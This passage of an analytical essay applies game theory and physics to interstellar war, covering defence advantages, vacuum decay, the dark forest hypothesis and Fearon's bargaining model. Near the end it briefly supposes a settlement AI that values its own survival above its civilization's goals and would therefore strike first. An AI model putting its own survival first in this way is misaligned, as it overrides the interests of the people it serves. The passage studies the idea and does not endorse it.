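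Millidge therefore places invasion at the end of the war. The attacker spends millions of years mapping the defender's galaxy and times its first projectiles to arrive together with the first laser beams. It then has to keep firing without knowing what it has hit, since the results of the first laser shot take 5 million years to see. If the bombardment wears down the defences, the attacker sends in small replicators, which grow in the wreckage and build lasers of their own. These can fire on targets hundreds or thousands of light years away instead of millions.

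The defender has to keep spare sensors and factories on obscure orbits, fire back, and find any replicators before they multiply. Millidge thinks watching a whole galaxy closely enough to find them is fairly easy in peacetime. It would be much harder under bombardment, and a single replicator that went unnoticed for long enough could undo much of the defender's work.

### Does conquest pay?

Even given the energy figures, the attacker might gain more than it spends, because a galaxy is such a long-lived asset. Suppose the attacker spends its entire output for 10 million years to win a similar galaxy with 10 billion years of output left. The war then uses 0.1% as much energy as the captured galaxy would provide. If nothing else mattered, the war would be worth fighting with a chance of victory just above one in a thousand.

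Retaliation raises the bar. Let p be the chance of winning the whole galaxy, c the cost of the war as a share of what a galaxy is worth, and q the share of its own galaxy that the attacker expects to lose. An attack pays only if

p > c + q

In this example, an attacker that expects to lose 5% of its galaxy needs more than a 5.1% chance of winning. Millidge and Wiblin both advise defenders to keep the means to strike back. But a cautious attacker would disperse before starting a war, and this would protect the attacker as well as dispersal protects the defender, so q might be small. A billion years of war at full output would make c 10%, but an attacker making no progress could stop long before that.

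The answer therefore depends mostly on p, the probability that an attacker could ever wipe out a mature, prepared civilization. Millidge considers this extremely unlikely. That seems plausible, given how hard invasion is, but it is a judgement about a very complicated war. It matters whether p is 1% or one in a million, and nobody has a way to calculate it. Both sides could also make a deal to avoid the losses of fighting.

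If Millidge is right, whoever settles a galaxy first will usually keep it. Wiblin expects a stable patchwork of civilizations, whose shares depend almost entirely on how the settlement phase goes. This makes war less attractive but also gives civilizations a reason to race for empty galaxies.

### Where the advantage shrinks

At first contact, the settlements closest to the other civilization are the newest, so they may not have had as much time to prepare as the defender in Millidge's argument. Settlers who travel at 80% of light speed need 125,000 years to cross a galaxy 100,000 light years wide. If securing the galaxy takes only that long, about 1% of the galaxies along the border would still be insecure when the other side's settlers arrived. If it takes 10 million years, nearly all of them would be.

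Starlifting could take that long, because lifting all of the Sun's gas out of its gravity takes about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 20 million years, although fusing some of the lifted hydrogen would make it far faster. Millidge expects short wars over galaxies that both sides reach at about the same time. These wars would put only a thin layer of each civilization at risk, but they are the most likely kind at a first meeting.

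They would also take place inside a galaxy, where Millidge gives the defender only a small advantage. Between stars 10 light years apart, an attacker's aim is out of date by 20 years, compared with 5 million years for an attack from Andromeda. A habitat that changes speed by 1 metre per second is then at most about 630,000 kilometres from its predicted position, and a laser with the power of a single Sun-like star can light that whole area at more than 200,000 times the intensity of normal sunlight. A change of about 500 metres per second would reduce this to normal sunlight, but the habitat would have to make such a change every 20 years rather than every 5 million.

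Preparing for war makes a civilization less efficient even if no war comes. Fast, powerful minds need their parts close together, because signals between them travel no faster than light. A signal crosses a computer the size of Earth in about 0.04 seconds but takes years to pass between habitats several light years apart. Dyson spheres use starlight efficiently but can't dodge attacks. A civilization can't safely stay compact until it detects a threat, because laser beams arrive without warning and its neighbours may have powerful lasers for peaceful purposes, such as sending energy between stars. If compact structures are worth much more than scattered ones, a civilization might give up a large share of its potential for safety, or it might accept the risk.

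The assumption of equal powers is a simplification, not circular as the review claims, but it does leave out the important possibility that an attacker could turn the output of dozens of galaxies on one. About 70 galaxies would lie within 20 million light years of a typical border galaxy, and roughly half of them would belong to the other side. The defenders' energy advantage in deflecting projectiles looks big enough to offset such a concentrated attack, but they may not be able to track and engage so many projectiles.

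Millidge leaves out espionage, cyberattacks and propaganda. On cyberattacks, Millidge expects defenders to win because the mathematics of cryptography favours them. On propaganda, Millidge assumes a unified AI civilization that corrects any errors in its own thinking. A message that could subvert the AIs in charge would be a formidable weapon, because it would travel at light speed and leave the galaxy's resources intact for the attacker. Turchin and Denkenberger's malicious message works only on a listener without advanced AI, but mature civilizations might still be vulnerable to each other's messages.

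There is also a case for the attacker in military theory. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025), an article in the journal *Space and Defense*, argues that offence has the advantage in space conflicts between states. On land, defenders benefit from concealment, fortified positions and nearby supplies, and offensives tend to lose momentum. Kleitz argues that space is too transparent and remote for these factors to help defenders much, and recommends defending by immediate counterattack.

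That sounds right for satellites, which follow predictable orbits far from the factories that could replace them. It applies poorly to a war between galaxies, where the defender has its supplies nearby and an enormous volume to move around in. But Millidge would agree that anything on a predictable path in open space is an easy target. Kleitz also warns that an advantage for the attacker increases the incentive to strike first, which is also the basis of the dark forest argument.

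### Ruin without conquest

Space could favour the defender against attackers who want resources, yet offer little protection from those who only want to do harm, just as a country with nuclear missiles can destroy cities it could never occupy. Millidge notes that an attacker motivated by ideology could keep up a siege indefinitely using a small share of its energy. Wiblin doubts that many would, since the war would be visible across the universe and might bring in third parties. An attacker that objected to something specific about its neighbour could probably negotiate a change using fewer resources than a war would take.

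Vacuum decay would be far more destructive than a siege. The quantum fields that fill space may be in a "false vacuum", a state that is stable against small disturbances but has more energy than some other possible state. If so, a large enough bubble of the lower-energy state would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Defenders would have almost no warning, and neither dispersal nor lasers would help.

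Physicists disagree about whether advanced technology could trigger vacuum decay. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) approached 105 researchers and got 20 replies. On average, respondents gave a 45.6% chance that our vacuum is false, with answers ranging from about 0% to 95%. They were also asked how likely it is that, if the vacuum is false, arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay. Eleven said 0% and five said 90% or more, so the average is not close to most of their answers. Stone and colleagues report that average as 18.8%, but the answers they describe imply at least 25%.

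Several of those who answered 0% argued that if anything could trigger decay, it would already have done so, in the heat of the early universe or in some violent event since. *Destroying the universe*, an essay on the physics, gives a reason to doubt this. Pairs of particles have collided at enormous energies in nature, but precisely arranged collisions of many particles at once have never occurred, so the universe's survival is little evidence that such collisions couldn't trigger decay.

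According to the essay, triggering vacuum decay through the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, would take less than a kilojoule of energy. But it would also require creating a vast number of Higgs particles in a tiny shell, all moving inwards in step, and no known method comes close to that precision. The essay estimates a chance of about 90% that our vacuum is false and about 25% that an advanced civilization could deliberately trigger its decay. Most of the 25% comes from possible effects of quantum gravity, and the essay describes that part of the estimate as a guess.

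Even a chance well below 25% would be alarming, but an attacker couldn't use vacuum decay to take a galaxy, because it leaves nothing to capture and usually kills the attacker too. The essay includes a simple model in which bubbles spread at light speed until the expansion of the universe stops them. In that model, an attacker that sent out a device at nearly light speed would escape the bubble only if the device went off more than halfway to the farthest point that light can ever reach. Neighbours at a border are much too close for that. The attackers that might still use it on a neighbour are those that prefer mutual destruction to sharing the universe, or that care only about the near future. A civilization could also threaten to trigger decay without wanting to, or trigger it by accident.

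The risk of an accident grows with the number of independent actors. If 100 billion settled star systems could each trigger vacuum decay, each would need to have less than a one in 10 trillion chance of doing so per century to keep the total risk below 1%. A civilization might achieve this among its own settlements by sending AI systems to monitor them. It could not monitor a civilization that arose independently unless the two agreed on inspections.

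Other hypothetical weapons of this kind would be easier to defend against. Strange matter might convert ordinary matter it touches into more strange matter, and self-replicating machines might be built to destroy all life. Both would spread more slowly than light and would have to cross the gaps between galaxies, where defenders could watch for them.

Distance protects against vacuum decay only on the largest scales. In the essay's model, settlements at the edge of an expanding civilization can survive if they keep moving outwards fast enough that decay bubbles from behind never catch them. A frontier that has run into another civilization can't keep moving outwards, so it can't escape this way.

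## Is it rational to strike first, as the dark forest hypothesis says?

A civilization that wants nothing its neighbour owns might still attack, for fear of being attacked first. The dark forest hypothesis holds that every civilization should attack every other for this reason. The name comes from Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest*, which compares civilizations to armed hunters in a forest who shoot any other hunter on sight.

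The argument in the novel starts from two axioms: survival is the first need of any civilization, and civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. Liu adds a "chain of suspicion", in which neither side can be sure that the other is peaceful, or that the other believes their own side is peaceful, and so on without end. He also adds a "technological explosion", in which a backward civilization may overtake a more advanced one in less time than it takes the two to exchange messages, so even a weak neighbour may be dangerous. The conclusion is that a civilization should hide its position and destroy any other it finds.

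Hiding and striking are separate recommendations, and hiding is the older one. In 1983 the astrophysicist and novelist David Brin reviewed explanations for the "Great Silence", the lack of any sign of aliens. In one of them, the deadly probes scenario, somebody's machines roam the galaxy and destroy young civilizations. This is also called the Berserker hypothesis, after a series of science fiction stories. Sandberg and Armstrong (2013), in *Hunters in the dark*, applied game theory to this scenario two years before Liu's novel appeared in English. The economist Noah Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, points out that Liu greatly changed the earlier idea, in which a few killers give everyone else good reason to hide, by claiming that it is rational for everyone to become a killer.

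Game theorists call the mechanism behind that claim the Hobbesian trap, in which two parties who would both prefer peace attack because they fear each other. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, trace it to Thomas Hobbes, who listed "diffidence", or distrust, among the causes of quarrel. Striking first had supporters during the Cold War. According to Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, a US military study group proposed in a 1954 briefing that President Eisenhower provoke a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew too large. Eisenhower didn't, and fear of retaliation was one of the main reasons no such war followed.

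### A strike as a gamble

Suppose a civilization values its survival at 100, and a neighbour has a 5% chance of destroying it if left alone. Waiting then has an expected loss of 5. If a strike is sure to work and uses resources worth 1, the civilization should attack, because it loses only 1. If the strike also carries a 10% chance of fatal retaliation, the expected loss from striking is 1 + 10 = 11, and the civilization should wait.

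More generally, let M be the value of survival, K the cost of a strike, p the chance that the neighbour attacks, and ρ the chance that a strike brings fatal retaliation. Striking is the better choice only if

p > ρ + K/M

In the example, ρ has to be below 4% for a first strike to be rational. Placing a higher value on survival makes K/M vanish, but p must still be greater than ρ. A civilization that puts survival above everything has as much reason to fear retaliation as to fear attack, so Liu's first axiom supports caution about striking as well as about holding back.

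The case for striking therefore depends on assumptions that keep ρ close to zero. The strike must kill everyone who could hit back, or the survivors must never learn who did it. It must also not prompt a third party to remove the attacker. Finally, the strike must require few resources, and the two sides must have no way to reassure each other, since talking might lower p with smaller losses than a war would bring.

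Korhonen estimates the risk of punishment by multiplying four probabilities: that the attacker has identified the right targets, that it hits them hard enough, that the victim permanently loses the ability to retaliate, and that no other civilization steps in. The table applies the results to the example above, where waiting loses 5.

| Attacker's confidence in each condition | Chance of punishment | Expected loss from striking, if punishment is fatal |
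|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34% | 35 |
| 95% | 18.5% | 19.5 |
| 99% | 3.9% | 4.9 |

The attacker has to be 99% sure of every condition to break even. Treating the four conditions as independent is crude, and some punishments would be far from fatal, but 99% confidence about an alien civilization would be hard to reach. Korhonen estimates that even if a million civilizations were spread evenly through the Milky Way, neighbours would typically be about 200 light years apart. The attacker would see the target as it was 200 years earlier, and its weapons would take at least another 200 years to arrive. The target would therefore have at least 400 years to build habitats far from its planet or send out ships. A few survivors would be enough to revive the threat, since 5,000 people whose numbers grew by 1% a year would reach 7 billion in about 1,400 years. (Korhonen says 700, which would take 2% growth.)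 The target might even be a decoy, built by a more advanced civilization to find out who attacks.

*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) argues that civilizations have a strong motive to hide or to send out killer probes of their own, because vessels traveling at almost the speed of light give so little warning. But a surprise attack prevents retaliation only if it leaves no survivors able to strike back.

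### Does suspicion feed on itself?

The example holds p at 5%. According to the chain of suspicion, p will rise, because even a peaceful neighbour might attack out of fear, and each side knows this about the other. *Dark Forest Theory* (Ou, 2026) tests the idea with a game of incomplete information, in which the players don't know each other's true intentions, and proves the results in Lean, a proof-checking language.

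Ou first shows that Liu's two axioms don't imply that striking first is rational. Two civilizations could satisfy both axioms and still live in peace if they could verify each other's intentions, if something punished aggressors, or if strikes rarely worked. The argument needs further conditions: nobody enforces agreements, intentions stay unverifiable, messages take too long for cooperation to develop, technology can advance suddenly, and striking first brings an advantage.

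In the game, two civilizations have found each other. A strike kills with probability q. If it fails, it reveals the attacker, and the target's return strike also kills with probability q. If r is the chance that the other side strikes, then striking first is better when

r > 1 − q + K/(qM)

With K = 1 and M = 100 as before, a civilization that sees a 5% chance of being attacked is justified in striking first only if strikes succeed more than about 96% of the time. If they succeed 70% of the time, it has to see more than a 31% chance of being attacked.

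The chain of suspicion, as the novel presents it, amounts to saying that r grows at every step of reasoning. If a share π of civilizations will strike regardless, then

next r = π + (1 − π) × current r

Starting from 5%, fear rises to 9.75%, then 14.3%, and continues toward certainty. But the formula oddly assumes that a 10% fear drives exactly 10% of peaceful civilizations to strike, a 20% fear drives 20%, and so on. If all peaceful civilizations have the same 31% threshold for striking, a 5% fear drives none of them to strike, and the chain stops at the first step.

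This removes the novel's proof, but a danger remains. If each side expects the other to strike, each should strike, so mutual attack is also self-sustaining. Game theorists call this a stag hunt: mutual restraint is better for both, but only for players who trust each other enough. For someone who thinks a peaceful neighbour is as likely to strike as to wait, and for whom K is negligible next to M, striking is the better bet when

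q > (1 − π)/2

With π at 5%, striking is the safer bet in this sense when q, the chance that a strike succeeds, is above 47.5%. Ou proves that when each side has a slightly noisy estimate of q, both will settle on whichever action is the safer bet. Peaceful civilizations could therefore destroy each other if a single strike were usually fatal. This is the best argument for the hypothesis, and it depends almost entirely on q.

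Hiding can be rational under much weaker assumptions than striking first. Suppose that broadcasting raises a civilization's chance of discovery by 10 percentage points, and that discovery raises its risk of destruction by 20 points. Broadcasting then raises its risk of destruction by 2 points, so hiding is better unless the gains from contact, plus the savings from not having to hide, are worth more than 2% of the value of survival. A few civilizations within range that kill those they discover are enough to create this risk, whether or not killing is rational.

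### What simulated civilizations do

In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) simulated two civilizations with beliefs about each other's strength and morals. Their technology grows along an S-shaped curve, and on each turn one of them can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack always destroys a weaker target within range. A civilization loses 1 point if it is destroyed. A "selfish" civilization loses nothing by attacking, while a "weakly universalist" one, which dislikes destroying others, loses 0.1 points. In the experiments on preemption, the weaker civilization may be about to overtake the stronger one.

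| The stronger civilization | Its picture of the weaker one | How often it strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Acts at random, or is rational and selfish | Always |
| Weakly universalist | Acts at random | More often the surer it is that the other will overtake it |
| Weakly universalist | Rational, with the same morals | Never |
| Weakly universalist | Rational, with a 50% chance of being selfish | Up to 23% of the time |

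The first row follows almost directly from the set-up. A selfish civilization's strike is free, certain to work and safe, so any fear is enough to make it attack. The last row is more interesting, because doubt about the other side's morals makes strikes happen again between civilizations that would both rather not attack. The 23% has a margin of error of nearly 25 percentage points. But in all four cases where the stronger side was fairly sure of losing its lead, the figure was between 14% and 23%, compared with zero when it knew the other's morals. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

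In these runs, the weakly universalist civilization struck less once it reasoned about what its neighbour wanted instead of treating it as random. The study's title suggests, by contrast, that thinking harder about the other side makes the trap worse.

Kuusela and Roy leave out delay, communication and third parties, and assume each side knows where the other is. Ou ran simulations with light-speed delays, return strikes and third parties. In one version, a hundred civilizations pass on their habits to successors. When 10% were hostile and strikes worked 70% of the time, the share that broadcast fell from 70% to at most 5%. Striking also fell, to at most 2% of the non-hostile civilizations, even though it should have been safer at q = 0.7. Most victims hadn't yet found their attackers, so killing them removed few threats and exposed the attackers. Striking survived only when 30% of civilizations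 were hostile, strikes worked 95% of the time and third parties couldn't see them.

In a second version, civilizations grow at different rates and decide using Ou's formulas. Non-hostile civilizations struck 68% of those they found that were at least five times smaller than themselves, but only 1% of their peers and none that were larger. They struck even in runs with no hostile civilizations. These strikes depended on a very small loss to the attacker, 0.05% of the value of survival, and almost stopped when that loss rose to 5%. When all civilizations had the same fixed capability, none struck first.

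### Who else might be watching?

Much of the recent work adds third parties, who could witness an attack, to the two-player game. The debate began with *A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018), which argued that two civilizations unable to translate each other's messages could fall into a Hobbesian trap, in which each attacks for fear that the other will. *Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024) replies that if we found one civilization nearby, there would probably be many more that we hadn't found. Since we and our neighbour would both have survived among them, something probably keeps civilizations from attacking. If both sides reason this way, each expects the other to hold back, and in a stag hunt that makes holding back the best choice for both.

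The argument is clever, but it leaves open what that something is. In an interview with Robin George Andrews for *What if aliens exist—but they're just hiding from us?*, a National Geographic article updated in 2025, Jebari suggests either a galactic empire that keeps the peace or the difficulty of attacking across interstellar space. The argument is also subject to a selection effect, because even in a violent galaxy, every civilization that can think about the question has survived so far and would draw the same comforting conclusion until it was attacked.

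In Korhonen's more specific mechanism, witnesses have reason to fear a proven killer and might remove it. These witnesses could include the victim's colonies or even the attacker's relatives. But intervening is risky and benefits everyone, so each witness would prefer that another did it. The same problem weakens the dark forest hypothesis. Navarro and Pereau (2026), in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, treat killing an exposed civilization as a volunteer's dilemma, in which each hunter wants it dead but hopes another will kill it. Smith similarly asks who does the exterminating if everyone is hiding.

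Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examines 16 earlier treatments and finds that ten assume a known set of players. Dam drops the assumption. A civilization that wants to survive as long as possible has located a neighbour, but it can never be certain that nobody else is close enough to respond. Suppose that striking would be the best choice if nobody else acted. Dam proves that it remains the best choice, whatever else the civilization believes, only if the chance that an unseen party acts is no more than

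w = m / (m + a(n − 1))

where m is the extra survival time that the strike would bring if nobody else acted, a is the chance of getting through one period when nobody attacks, and n is the number of later periods that count.

In Dam's example, the neighbour is certain to attack in every later period. With two later periods and a = 0.9, striking gives an expected survival of 2.63 periods and doing nothing gives 1.91, so m is about 0.72 and w is about 0.445. Even against a known aggressor, then, a 45% chance that a stranger will act is enough to make it unclear whether striking is better. Over 200 periods this limit drops to 4%, but only because strangers might rescue a civilization that does not strike. If strangers never help, the limit stays near 47%.

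Dam's limit is a worst case. Above it, some beliefs about the strangers favour restraint and others still favour attack. The same reasoning applies to arguments for restraint, so Dam recommends neither. But the proof does undermine any argument that, like the novel's, considers only the hunter and the prey and concludes that the hunter must shoot, unless the hunter knows that every other choice would lead to its own destruction.

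### Could the two sides talk?

Liu's hunters don't try to talk, and they might fail if they did. *Stranger danger* (Hickman and Boatright, 2017) argues that two species could exchange mathematics by radio, because the structure of a mathematical message helps the recipient interpret it. Words are harder because their meaning depends on a shared way of life, and Hickman and Boatright expect failed attempts to cause suspicion. Even if two civilizations understood each other, a hostile one could send the same friendly message as a peaceful one. A message is therefore evidence of peaceful intent only if a hostile sender would lose more by sending it than it would gain from being trusted.

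Steven Firth rejects the Hobbesian approach altogether in a 2023 paper in the journal *Space Policy*. According to Universe Today's *First Contact Could Turn Out Well for Humanity*, Firth argues that the trap arises because both sides think only about avoiding the worst outcome. In Firth's view, we would know a good deal about any aliens we met, because they would have evolved under the same physics and could not have built their technology without cooperating. Firth therefore argues that both sides should consider the rewards of contact, and proposes "axioms of first contact", including that communication is possible and that contact is unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

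Firth is right that the rewards matter. In the example, if a peaceful neighbour were worth more than about 4.2 to us alive, waiting would beat even a sure strike. (Waiting would lose 5 on average but gain 95% of that value, while the strike would lose 1.) Someone who ranks survival above all else would ignore that gain, so the axiom can change the answer. But the trap doesn't require unusual caution, because the sure strike in the example had a lower average loss than waiting. Cooperation within a species is weak evidence of kindness to other species. Hickman and Boatright note that cooperating humans wiped out most of the large animals of the Americas.

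People disagree about whether Earth should send messages to other civilizations. Douglas Vakoch favours inviting contact, while Brin objects that the senders are risking everyone's future, and Stephen Hawking compared alien contact to Columbus's arrival in the Americas. Korhonen considers messages fairly low-risk, because a paranoid listener would have to suspect a trap. Earth has also been leaking radio and radar signals for decades, and a message adds to the danger only if it reaches a hostile civilization that would not otherwise have detected us. The dark forest argument is therefore a modest reason for silence, though a message can't be recalled once sent.

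### Why has nobody struck Earth?

Earth was detectable long before radio, because its atmosphere has contained oxygen, a sign of life that a large enough telescope could see, for more than two billion years. A hostile civilization anywhere in the Milky Way would have needed only about 200,000 years to see the oxygen and send a weapon at nearly the speed of light, so it has had time to do so 10,000 times over. It could also search with probes. The LessWrong discussion *dark forest theories* points out that a civilization with the power output of one star could send self-replicating probes to every star in its galaxy within a few million years and disguise where they came from.

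Defenders of the hypothesis can explain Earth's survival in several ways. The hunters might ignore microbes and wait for technology, but Korhonen calls that a deeply flawed strategy, because it gives the target time to spread while the attack is on its way. The hunters might also be too far away, or have emerged too recently, to have struck Earth yet. A selection effect also makes Earth's survival weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it first appears, because nobody is left on the planets that were hit to ask the question. But that doesn't explain why thorough hunters would miss such an obvious target for so long.

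The planetary scientist Ian Crawford, also interviewed by Andrews, offers a version of the hypothesis with only one attacker, a civilization that once decided to destroy every inhabited planet it found. That would explain why we see no other civilizations, and it would justify hiding. It also answers the objection that at least one alien society would break the silence, because the attacker would destroy any that did. But a civilization bent on extermination for its own sake isn't caught in a Hobbesian trap, and its existence wouldn't make killing rational for anyone else.

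### Can the argument apply to expanding civilizations?

An expanding civilization can hardly hide, because the other side's border settlements can see it coming long before the frontiers meet. Liu's hunters would also find it the most alarming kind of neighbour. *Dark forest hypothesis*, an encyclopedia article, describes an alien in the trilogy's third novel who reasons that a species unafraid of the forest would "expand and attack without fear". A hunter who reasoned this way would want to kill an expanding civilization while it was still small.

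Light lag makes it nearly impossible for outsiders to strike a civilization before it expands. By the time observers a billion light years away see a civilization start to expand at 80% of light speed, it already holds a region 800 million light years in radius, ignoring the expansion of space.

After that, there are far too many targets. Suppose that a strike has a 99% chance of destroying each site, independently of the others, and that a single surviving site could retaliate fatally. The chance of destroying all of five sites is 95.1%, which is already too low to justify the strike in the example. For 1,000 sites, it is about 0.004%. An expander has millions of galaxies' worth of sites, so q, the chance that a strike eliminates the other side, is practically zero, and restraint becomes the safer choice in Ou's game.

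If the would-be attacker is also an expander, it has little reason to fear extinction. It might lose some border galaxies to a neighbour's surprise attack, but it might also lose some to retaliation if it struck first. Neither side's loss would come close to 100. Vacuum decay is the exception, but it is useless to an attacker that wants to survive. Technological leaps also stop mattering once both sides have reached the limits of what physics allows. Two mature expanders could still fight over territory, but they would no longer have the reason Liu's hunters have for striking first.

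The argument for striking first is stronger for civilizations that live around a single star. Korhonen considers these the most dangerous kind, because one fast projectile could ruin them and they know it. Two of them a few dozen light years apart, each able to launch such a projectile and neither yet settled elsewhere, would be close to the situation in the novel. But two civilizations would rarely be in this vulnerable phase at the same time. If the phase lasts 10,000 years, and the two starting dates differ by anything up to a billion years, the phases overlap in about one in 100,000 cases. Overlap is more likely if some civilizations never settle beyond their home star.

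A powerful civilization that finds a young one also fits Ou's second simulation, in which the strong strike the weak because doing so takes almost no effort. An expander could do this only where it already had machines nearby, and it would have little to fear from the young civilization. It might want to stop the newcomer from competing for territory later, but if it already holds the surrounding galaxies, it could contain it without killing anyone.

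New settlements at a frontier are a harder case. Korhonen notes that isolated colonies would make their own decisions about war, much as single-system civilizations do. Two rival settlements founded at about the same time in one galaxy could destroy each other while each was still confined to a few sites, and neither could consult home. Whether they would fear each other as Liu's hunters do depends partly on what the AI in charge wants. An AI that valued its own survival above all else would have the hunters' reason to strike first, but one that served the goals of its whole civilization could wait, because it would lose very little if its settlement fell.

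## Why would capable civilizations fight if both would lose by it?

War destroys resources that either side could have used. If two civilizations can predict roughly how a war between them would end, they could agree on that outcome in advance and share what the fighting would have destroyed. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes the central puzzle about war as the fact that wars recur even though they are costly. Some settlement would usually give both sides more than fighting, so an explanation has to show what keeps them from reaching one, not only that a state expects to gain by war.

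### The bargaining range

Fearon models war as a lottery in which both sides lose something whoever wins. Suppose civilizations A and B both want a stretch of frontier worth 100. If they fight, A has a 0.6 chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 15 in the war. On average, A gets 60 − 15 = 45 from fighting and B gets 40 − 15 = 25. A therefore prefers any share above 45 to war, and B prefers any share above 25, which leaves A with less than 75. The splits that give A between 45 and 75 are better for both sides than war, and they make up the bargaining range.

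In general, if p is A's chance of winning, and c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs as fractions of the prize, both prefer peace when

p − c_A < A's share < p + c_B

The range is as wide as the two sides' losses from the fighting added together, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. If each side would lose 40 to the fighting, the range runs from 20 to 100. If Millidge is right that conquering a prepared galaxy takes more resources than the galaxy is worth, an attacker would rather accept any share than fight for the whole galaxy.

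The result depends on three assumptions. Both sides know that there is a true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Neither would rather gamble for the whole prize than take a guaranteed share equal to what the gamble would win on average. And they can divide the prize, which is easy enough with a frontier of galaxies and stars.

Even an indivisible prize need not cause a war. Fearon points out that one side could compensate the other with something else, or they could draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts. A lottery that gives A a 60% chance of the whole frontier is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, compared with the 45 and 25 they get from war. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, note that the two sides don't need a referee to run a lottery, because they can use a natural source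 of randomness that both observe. Two civilizations might use the flickering of a distant quasar. But the loser may refuse to hand over the prize. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, therefore treats indivisible prizes as a problem of keeping promises.

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) extends Fearon's analysis to advanced AI. It considers agents that maximize expected utility, meaning they choose whatever gives the best average result by their own values. It argues that such agents end up in costly conflict mainly because they hide information, can't bind themselves to a deal, or commit to incompatible demands.

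Clifton and colleagues also list three rarer causes. The agents may face an indivisible prize and be unable to draw lots for it. They may settle into a bad equilibrium, like the mutual attack in a stag hunt. Or one may refuse every deal because it suspects the other punishes anyone who offers to cooperate. The researchers believe their full list is complete except for a few implausible edge cases, though their argument is informal. The list covers only conflict that is costly to everyone involved. An agent with conflict-prone preferences, such as spite, might mind war less, which would shrink the bargaining range.

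*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that luck partly determines whether a particular dispute ends in fighting. We can therefore use the list to find causes to remove, but not to estimate how often civilizations would fight.

### Hidden strength

Disagreement about who would win can leave no settlement that both sides prefer to war. Suppose the disputed resources are worth 100 and fighting would lose each side 15. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, it expects 65 from war and won't accept less. If B puts A's chance at 0.4, B expects 45 for itself and will concede at most 55. No division satisfies both. This happens whenever the gap between their estimates (here 40 points) is larger than their combined losses from fighting (30).

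Fearon asks how two rational sides could disagree so much. On a standard view in game theory, rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so each side must know something the other doesn't. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, but they also have a reason to lie.

Suppose B makes a single offer without knowing whether A is strong, with a 0.8 chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 0.4 chance. A strong A will fight unless it gets 65, while a weak A will accept 25. B can guarantee peace by offering 65, which leaves it with 35. If B offers 25 instead, it keeps 75 if A is weak, but a strong A will fight, and the war is worth only 5 to B. The low offer has the higher expected payoff if B thinks A is less than 57% likely to be strong. A strong A could announce its strength, but B would have no reason to believe it, because a weak A could make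 the same announcement and, if believed, raise its share from 25 to 65.

Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan's leaders were willing to compromise, but Russia underestimated their army. Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its strength, and explaining how it planned to win would have made it harder for Japan to win. A galaxy-scale civilization could face the same problem. Much of its strength might lie in scattered habitats and spare factories on obscure orbits, and revealing these to a rival would show the rival where to attack.

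Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humans and AI systems of roughly equal power, and argues that war is fairly likely. Some of the reasons also apply to first contact. The two sides would never have fought each other, their weapons might be unfamiliar, and they might analyse evidence differently. Two AIs that start from different assumptions could study the same data and still disagree about who would win, even if neither hid anything. But large telescopes would show each civilization roughly how much energy the other uses, and if technology has a ceiling, neither would have a secret invention far beyond the other's. The uncertainty would mostly be about where each side keeps its forces and how willing it is to use them.

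On Earth, fighting tends to remove uncertainty about each side's strength. Powell cites Fearon's observation that both sides usually understand each other's strength after a few years of civil war, so hidden information is a poor explanation for wars that last much longer. Between galaxies, light lag would make this learning extremely slow, so a war that began with a misjudgement could last a very long time.

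More information doesn't always prevent war, either. Powell argues that Britain went to war with Germany after learning enough about Hitler's demands to conclude that it would rather fight than meet them.

### Promises that neither side can enforce

Now suppose that A and B agree about everything, but A's chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.2 before they divide the frontier. B will then concede at most 20 + 15 = 35 to avoid a war, while A can expect 45 from fighting now. B would promise A a share of 50, but it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger, and A knows this. A therefore attacks, although both would have preferred a peaceful division that gave A 50.

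Powell shows that the same mechanism lies behind several kinds of war. In this simplified case, peace breaks down when

p_now − p_later > c_A + c_B

that is, when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. Here the shift is 40 and the saving is 30. Fearon adds that the declining side doesn't attack because it expects an attack later. It attacks because it expects to have to accept bad terms later.

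If war costs each side 40, A gets only 20 by fighting now, and B would later concede up to 60 rather than fight. Peace is then possible, but A still has to trust B to leave it at least 20.

Goldstein expects large power shifts between humans and AI because AI capabilities keep growing and sometimes jump. That reason no longer applies once both sides have mature technology, but local strength at a frontier can still change quickly. If A's settlers are well established in a galaxy when B's first probes land, A's advantage is greatest at that moment and shrinks as B's settlements grow. If the two groups are 50,000 light years apart, an offer and its answer take 100,000 years. In that time, B could spread across most of the galaxy and change the balance of power completely.

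The obvious remedy is for the rising side, B, to hand something over immediately instead of making promises. This works well where defence has the advantage, because A can keep what it receives even after B has grown stronger. It works less well in newly settled galaxies, where neither side has had time to prepare its defences.

An advantage from striking first also makes peace harder to enforce. Let p_f be A's chance of winning if A attacks first, and p_s its chance if B does. Fearon shows that a peace can hold without outside enforcement only if

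p_f − p_s < c_A + c_B

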